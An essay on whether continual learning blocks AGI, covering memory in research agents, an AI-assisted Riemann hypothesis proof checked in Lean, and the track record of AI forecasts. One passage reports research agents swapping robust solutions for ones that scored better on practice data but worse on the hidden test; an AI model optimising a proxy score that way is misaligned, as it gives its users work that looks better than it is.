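| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Memory made all five agents faster, but it clearly improved the final result only for Sonnet 4.6. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with memory led those without it by an average of 24 points, but by the end the lead was 1.2 points. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first valid solution sooner, by 9.2 minutes for Kimi K3 and 8.6 minutes for Sonnet 4.6. Agents with memory also began with better solutions, but they improved no faster from there. After allowing for both the timing and the quality of the first solution, the researchers found no remaining advantage for any agent.

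A second experiment replaced the full history with "insight cards", short summaries that the agents wrote about earlier experiments. Some agents got cards from the same series of problems and others got cards from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, irrelevant cards improved the final result over no cards about as much as relevant ones did. But very specific cards led Sonnet 4.6 to keep using a weaker type of model, and some agents applied an old lesson where it no longer held.

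On short projects, then, agents without memory can do nearly as well in the end, which weakens Bouchard's objection. This is much less clear for long projects. An agent that starts from nothing can rediscover half an hour's worth of lessons in half an hour, but not a year's worth in an afternoon. On one series, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain in final score from memory shrank as the time limit rose from 15 minutes to 60, because the agent without memory had time to catch up. But that experiment changed the time per problem, and never gave the agents more than five problems to remember. Most of the comparisons are also based on a single pair of runs.

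### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known case of AI speeding up research comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied a related function, the zeta function, and proposed that all its zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single line. If they do, the estimate is never far wrong.

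On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a news article in Japanese, he wrote in the note that serious work began on 6 October and that the main breakthrough, a combination of several known methods, came on 15 November.

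Alpöge chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. In its place Alpöge put a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with working out how many of them the proof needed. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compares the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

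A few months earlier, an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result, as Anthropic described in August. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%. It is hard to tell how much of the later success came from a better model and how much from Alpöge's guidance. His announcement didn't name the version of Claude he used, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

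AI may have brought the proof forward by much less than one would guess from six weeks' work on a problem that had been open for 167 years. A rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, became public on the same day. He had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. His draft runs to 900 pages, and he had shown it to other mathematicians months before, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls it credible and sees no major gaps, though Masullo says it isn't ready to submit.

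If Masullo's proof holds up, people would soon have found the answer without AI. AI could then have brought the answer forward by only a year or two, even if it cut one person's work from years to weeks. The same could happen with continual learning if several groups are already close to a solution. If nobody is close, a fast solution would save more time but would also be less likely.

### What the checkers confirmed

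Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines long, so people can't check it by reading. Lean can check it because a small part of the software, called the kernel, tests every step against basic rules of logic. But Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

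Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code contains no hidden assumption of the answer. A day later, two organisations reported that they had checked this too: the Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library of mathematics on which the proof depends. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certify "both the statement and the proof". They ran Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an invalid argument. They also worked from a passive copy of the proof so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

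HeadTopics reports that a reviewer named Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reran the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is therefore very unlikely to be wrong.

Alpöge's files also include a claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader statement on which many other results depend. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) notes that the two organisations endorsed the classical version. Sutherland's checks included statements related to the generalised version, so it has some independent support, but less than the classical one.

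No mathematician has reviewed the whole argument in the usual sense, because nobody has written it in a form people can follow. Alpöge admits that he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He first described a written version of 250,000 pages, then said the number was a joke, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. In the same article, the mathematician Abhishek Saha expects that mathematicians working together could cut the proof to under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

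Nobody knows yet whether the proof contains a new concept either, which matters for AI research. In March the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that people prize such problems because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's account of combining known methods suggests a new connection. OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, looks similar. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the October proof uses many things people "had toyed with" but never put together.

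These results are encouraging if continual learning needs only a clever combination of existing methods, which would fit Rich Sutton's view that known ideas can solve catastrophic forgetting. If continual learning needs the kind of new concept that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has in mind, the proofs are weaker evidence until mathematicians have understood them.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people understanding, so a computer's certificate isn't enough. This is a serious objection in mathematics, where people mostly want to know why something is true, but it matters less for AI research. A company could sell a model that learns on the job without knowing exactly why its training method works. But researchers who don't understand a method will probably find it harder to repair or extend, which could slow later work.

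### When no program can check the answer

Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. A model could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to produce a podcast. The other possibility it raises is that improving an AI model is enough like solving a mathematical problem that AI progress will speed up.

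The second possibility is plausible for some parts of AI research. A program that makes training run faster has a clear test, because anyone can time it. An AI can try thousands of versions and keep the fastest. A method that reduces forgetting in a small network also has a clear test. A researcher can train the network on one task, then on a second, and measure within minutes how much of the first it has forgotten.

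Nobody has an equally good test for a system that is supposed to keep getting better at a job over a year. The Riemann hypothesis had a precise statement long before anyone proved it, and Mathlib already contained that statement in code. By contrast, people still disagree about whether continual learning requires changes to the weights or whether good notes count. An AI that optimised for a benchmark could get a high score with a method that doesn't work in an office.

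The tests are also slow. One of Sutherland's checkers accepted the entire Riemann proof in just over three minutes and another in about 28, but testing whether a system is still improving after six months on the job takes six months. If researchers need ten rounds of these tests, each depending on the last, the tests alone take five years, however quickly AI proposes the next design. Testing many designs at once helps only with ideas that don't depend on the previous round's results.

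Researchers avoid most of this waiting by using small tests to decide which ideas to test at large scale. How much AI can speed up the search depends on how often a small test passes an idea that later fails. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed methods works, and a small test passes 90% of those that work. The calculation for 1,000 proposals follows.

- If the small test wrongly passes 1% of the bad methods, about ten bad ones get through, along with an average of 0.9 good ones. Researchers need about 12 large tests for every success.
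- If it wrongly passes 10%, about 100 bad ones get through, and researchers need about 112 large tests for every success.
- If it never passes a bad method, as with a sound proof checker, every method that gets through works.

An AI that proposes ideas ten times faster doesn't change these ratios. It brings success nearly ten times sooner if the small test is good and enough chips are available. If the test is poor, the AI mostly adds bad ideas to the queue for large experiments. An AI could help even more by designing a better small test, but current models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

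The agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* had a milder form of the same problem. They could score their solutions on practice data but not on the hidden test. In some cases, an agent found a robust solution and then replaced it with one that did better on the practice data but worse on the test. This happened even though the tasks were well defined and had numerical scores.

People can supply the judgement that the tests lack, as Alpöge did when he chose Stepanov's proof as the starting point. A researcher with good taste in ideas and a fast AI may solve problems that neither would solve alone. The number of such researchers and the time they need to understand the AI's output then limit the pace. There would be good reason to expect a larger speed-up if a small, quick test could reliably predict whether a system will keep learning over months, or if experts accepted agents'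 choices of research question as often as a colleague's.

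## How earlier judgments of obstacles turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted human-level AI within a decade or two, and their deadlines have passed without it. Sceptics have been more accurate about dates, but computers later did many of the specific tasks that sceptics thought they couldn't do. To judge both sides by the same standard, we need to ask what each person said was missing, what date or limit they inferred from it, and what happened.

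### Simon's forecasts and Dreyfus's reply

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, thought the field was missing very little. In a 1957 talk he predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

The chess prediction took 40 years to come true. According to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in AGIRecord's online collection of AI forecasts, the best chess programs were still well below master level in 1968. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the reigning world champion in a match.

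Simon's most quoted forecast is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Many writers date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser finds it unclear whether he meant anything like AGI. Taken literally, the forecast failed, because no machine in 1980 came close to being able to do all the work people could.

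In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared such claims with what the programs had done. He reported that a chess program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Across the field, he saw quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

Dreyfus blamed this partly on the way computers handle ambiguity. A chess program, for example, needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether capturing it would expose a check, and who is attacking. Some of these factors depend on which other pieces are in danger, so a complete definition is circular. A human player avoids this by defining danger only as precisely as the next move requires. Dreyfus thought a digital computer couldn't do the same, so it would either play crudely or get stuck in a loop.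 He concluded that real progress needed an entirely different type of computer, for which the brain was the only existing model.

The table compares his judgments with what computers later did.

| Task | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Progress likely | A program worked out perfect play in 2007. |
| Chess | Possible only to a small extent | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. |
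| Go | Possible only to a small extent | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best players in 2016. |
| Proving theorems that have no mechanical procedure | Possible only to a small extent | A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996. |
| Translating natural language | Out of reach | Free online translation was good enough for much everyday text by the 2010s. |
| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach | Image classifiers improved sharply from 2012. |

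Dreyfus was wrong about different premises in different cases. In chess, he was wrong that world-class play required the ability to tolerate ambiguity. Deep Blue lacked that ability, but it examined about 200 million positions a second, and this depth of search made up for its cruder judgment.

Dreyfus was right that machine translation needed a new idea, but wrong that it needed a new type of computer. Early systems looked up words in an electronic dictionary, and in 1966 an advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text any time soon. The American government then cancelled its funding for translation research. Good results came decades later, from systems that learned from huge collections of text.

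Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. Muehlhauser quotes him as writing in 1963 that first-rate translation would require some notion of meaning, and that this might take "some time and significant innovation". In 1961 he had suggested that such problems might need a computer in which no single component does a simple, describable job. Neural networks work like this, although they run on ordinary digital hardware.

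Muehlhauser finds Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s methods largely correct and impressive in hindsight. He points out that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. On this reading, Dreyfus was right more often, but his argument sets no limit on later methods. Someone in 1965 would have been right to use his report to reject Simon's ten-year deadline, but wrong to use it to rule out a computer chess champion altogether.

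### Winograd schemas

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on questions about ambiguous pronouns, called Winograd schemas. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the computer has to say what "it" is. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People find such questions easy. The test's designers thought a computer would need to know something about objects and sizes to answer them, because both versions of the sentence use almost the same words.

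At a 2016 competition, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly. By 2019 a language model had reached 90%. Its developers had trained it on a lot of text and then on many similar questions, without giving it a separate store of facts about the world.

The researchers who reported the 90% result also doubted that it showed common sense. They built a larger test, WinoGrande, and filtered out questions that a model could answer from statistical clues in the wording. The best model scored 79%, and people scored 94%, so some of the earlier success probably came from clues the original test's designers hadn't noticed. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, so further scaling and training closed much of that gap as well.

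Two of the original test's developers later agreed that models had beaten it, but they didn't accept that the models therefore had common sense. A 2016 prediction that no program would pass the test within ten years would have been wrong, but we can't say whether a prediction that AI would still lack common sense was wrong too, because passing the test didn't settle that question.

### Self-driving cars and reliability

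The obstacles to self-driving cars lasted longer than early demonstrations suggested. In 2007 several cars drove themselves through a mock town with other traffic, in a race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. By 2026 its cars were carrying passengers in several American cities, but people still did the driving in most places.

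A demonstration is too short to reveal much about reliability. A car that needs a human to take over once every 1,000 miles on average will finish a 20-mile demonstration without help about 98% of the time, compared with 99.998% for a car that needs help once every million miles. Someone watching one trip could hardly tell them apart, although the second car is a thousand times more reliable.

Showing that a self-driving car is safe also takes a lot of driving. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a company's cars had the same rate, the chance of no fatal crash in *n* hundred million miles would be about e⁻ⁿ. That falls to 5% at *n* = 3, so the company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its cars were at least as safe as human drivers. Simulation and data on minor crashes can help, but they are less direct evidence.

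In 2023 Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that language models might be like his own Tesla, which seemed able to do everything but still had a long way to go on reliability. He didn't expect the models to disappoint economically, but he thought that if they did, the most likely reason would be that people still had to check all the answers.

The comparison has held up better in some kinds of work than in others. For invoices or legal documents, checking can take almost as long as doing the work, and a car can't undo a collision. In programming, however, an AI can run a test, see that its code fails and try again. Transformer goes as far as saying that language models "have taken over software engineering", even though they make mistakes and don't learn in the strict sense. Unreliability therefore delays AI most where mistakes are serious and hard to notice in time.

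Pessimists about driverless cars have been wrong too. Someone who thought in early 2023 that the cars might still be decades away could have defended that view more easily by specifying how many cities they had to operate in, or in what weather.

### Two predictions about continual learning

Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning was another problem that is "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer contrasts this with Patel's more pessimistic essay from June and with Sutskever's later agreement with Patel. As Transformer quotes him, Amodei gave no date for a solution and didn't describe the evidence, so no result could clearly prove him wrong. Later results mildly support his view, since agents with frozen weights now improve with practice on several tests.

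Sholto Douglas predicted more boldly that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He set a deadline but didn't define "satisfying," so the grade depends on what the word means. If it means that models on sale learn by changing their own weights, the prediction looks wrong as the year closes, because developers still freeze the weights when they release a model. If any lasting improvement at a job counts, 2026 brought progress but not a solution. The best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved about a quarter of the possible gain from memory, and nobody had shown that an agent could keep improving over months in the same job.

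Hassabis still named continual learning as an obstacle in October, though he had every reason to announce a solution if he thought one existed. This supports a negative grade for the forecast that it would be solved. The sceptics weren't clearly right either, since Bouchard's claim that language models had made no progress on it has held up at least as badly.

Douglas's date was optimistic but not absurd, because researchers already had candidate methods. Transformer describes two from Google. Titans, published in December 2024, adds a small memory module to a large frozen model. The module changes its own weights when its input is surprising. Nested Learning, from November 2025, is inspired by the brain. If they moved from research to product as quickly as reasoning models did, Titans could have led to a product in 2026 and Nested Learning in 2027. At the slower pace of the Transformer architecture,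 the dates would be 2029 and 2030. Both estimates assume that the methods work at full scale, which is the most important question for a forecaster.

Douglas also said that robotics would start working "much, much faster than people expect". This prediction can't be graded because he didn't say which people he meant or what they expected.

### What collections of forecasts show

In 1972, a survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI when computers would match adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. So about 59% expected it by 2022 and were wrong. But nearly three quarters rejected dates as early as Simon's, so the field at that time looks less reckless than its famous quotations suggest.

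Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which they reduced to a single year. Just over a third of the dates were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. The dates often differed by fifty years or more, so many must be badly wrong no matter when AGI arrives.

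The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that Armstrong and Sotala separated experts from non-experts using a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. The spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert, so the same person could appear in both groups, as Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks did. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding in 2026 without the correction.

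Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background, and the groups looked different.

| Forecaster | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, though Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so this difference doesn't show which group was better informed.

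Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", which is steady work with known methods, from "insight", which is finding an unexpected idea. This part of their study doesn't depend on the faulty column. People can often predict how long grind will take, but it is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they thought its age suggested that a solution was probably not imminent.

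The proof came 14 years later. In 2012 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 153 years, so the rule *t* / (*T* + *t*) gave a 14/167 chance, or about 8%, of a solution within 14 years. One surprise doesn't refute an 8% forecast, but it shows why a problem's age is a poor guide to when it will be solved if the tools for working on it change. Nobody in 2012 had an AI that could supply key steps of such a proof. Armstrong and Sotala add that it is even harder to predict when the insights needed for AGI will come, because the Riemann hypothesis at least had a precise statement.

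More recently, experts have been too cautious about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well the best AI would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions. The median forecast for 2026 was 14%, and a model reached 33%. The forecast and the result may refer to different sets of problems, so the size of the error is uncertain. The Institute still thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. ARC-AGI-3 scores also rose much faster in 2026 than one would have expected from the first results.

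These errors are some reason to suspect that the same panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is too late. They are weaker evidence than they look, because competition problems have checkable answers, and AI has been improving fastest on problems of that kind. Sarma and colleagues also warn that skill at short, well-defined forecasts may not carry over to a question like AGI. By the same reasoning, people who forecast a programming benchmark poorly may not be equally wrong about AGI.

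### Why the record is hard to score

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon can be proved wrong decades before forecasts that it is far off. Simon's twenty-year forecast ran out in 1980, but a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2080 can be proved wrong before then only if AGI arrives sooner. Until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have been too early, however good the reasoning behind it. So although the failure of past optimists is good evidence that their methods were unreliable, it is poor evidence that today's sceptics have better ones.

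Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 people who mistimed predictions about AI or automation, all but one of whom predicted too early a date. The list is, by its own description, a curated sample with one failure per person. It can't be used to estimate how often optimists are wrong, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. It also excludes sceptics who never gave a date.

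Larger collections have similar problems. Muehlhauser examined 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The search had found only three forecasts made from 1971 to 1992, although AI had a commercial boom in the 1980s. Researchers had apparently learned not to give dates publicly, and a record that leaves out cautious people makes a field look more confident than it was.

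Some famous forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also exaggerated what its robot could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky was an optimist, and wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", but it is doubtful that he gave the much shorter deadline.

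Changing definitions can also help both sides. A sceptic can respond to a success by saying that the task didn't need intelligence after all. In June 2026, for example, Gary Marcus named true invention in science as something AI still lacked. Five months later, Claude supplied key steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus could reasonably answer that combining known methods isn't true invention, but without an earlier definition nobody could tell whether he had changed his standard. Optimists can lower the standard. In 1957 Simon was already saying that there were machines that think, learn and create.

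Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development. Warnings about an obstacle might do the same. If Patel's essay persuaded researchers to work on continual learning, it may have helped bring the solution closer. The date he forecast could turn out to be too late even if it was a sensible estimate when he made it.

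### What a gradable claim would state

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a 2025 post, is easier to check than most writing on the subject. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, and describes a fast and a slow path. The fast path, with AGI within three or four years, would require at least one breakthrough a year as large as reasoning models, probably including continual learning. Nearly all of the post's indicators should then show major progress by 2026. On the slow path, tasks that take people more than a few hours would be especially difficult for models.

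Part of each path has already turned out wrong. By May 2026 the best models had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, which counts against the slow path. The fast path required the training methods behind reasoning models to work on tasks without clear right answers, but in METR's November tests models were still weak at tasks that needed judgment. It is harder to say whether there was a breakthrough in each year, because the post doesn't explain who would decide what counts as one.

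A gradable claim about an obstacle would settle such questions in advance. The table gives an example with invented numbers, based on Patel's test of an AI video editor.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The ability | Getting better at one job over six months |
| The task | Choosing and editing clips for one podcast |
| What the system may use | Any method, including notes and retraining, but no more help than a new employee gets |
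| The standard | In the sixth month, reviewers who don't know who made the clips like them at least as much as those of a human editor who started on the same day |
| A check that learning caused the result | The system clearly beats a copy that has no memory of the earlier months |
| Date and probability | 20% by the end of 2028 |
| What follows for AGI | A 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2032 if a system passes by the end of 2028, and 10% if none does |

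The last two rows also fix the forecaster's overall chance of AGI by the end of 2032:

0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 16%

If the same person elsewhere says that AGI by then is 5% likely, at least one of the numbers has to change.

Others can score the 20% forecast at the end of 2028 without waiting for AGI. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a system passes, a 20% forecast scores 0.64 and a 70% forecast scores 0.09. If none passes, they score 0.04 and 0.49. A single result could be luck, so the method is useful only when each person has made many such forecasts.

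The final row can also be tested before 2032. If a system passes in 2028, the forecaster should raise their probability of AGI by the end of 2032 to about 40%, unless other news lowers it. If they leave it at 16% without any such news, the missing ability wasn't their reason for expecting AGI later.
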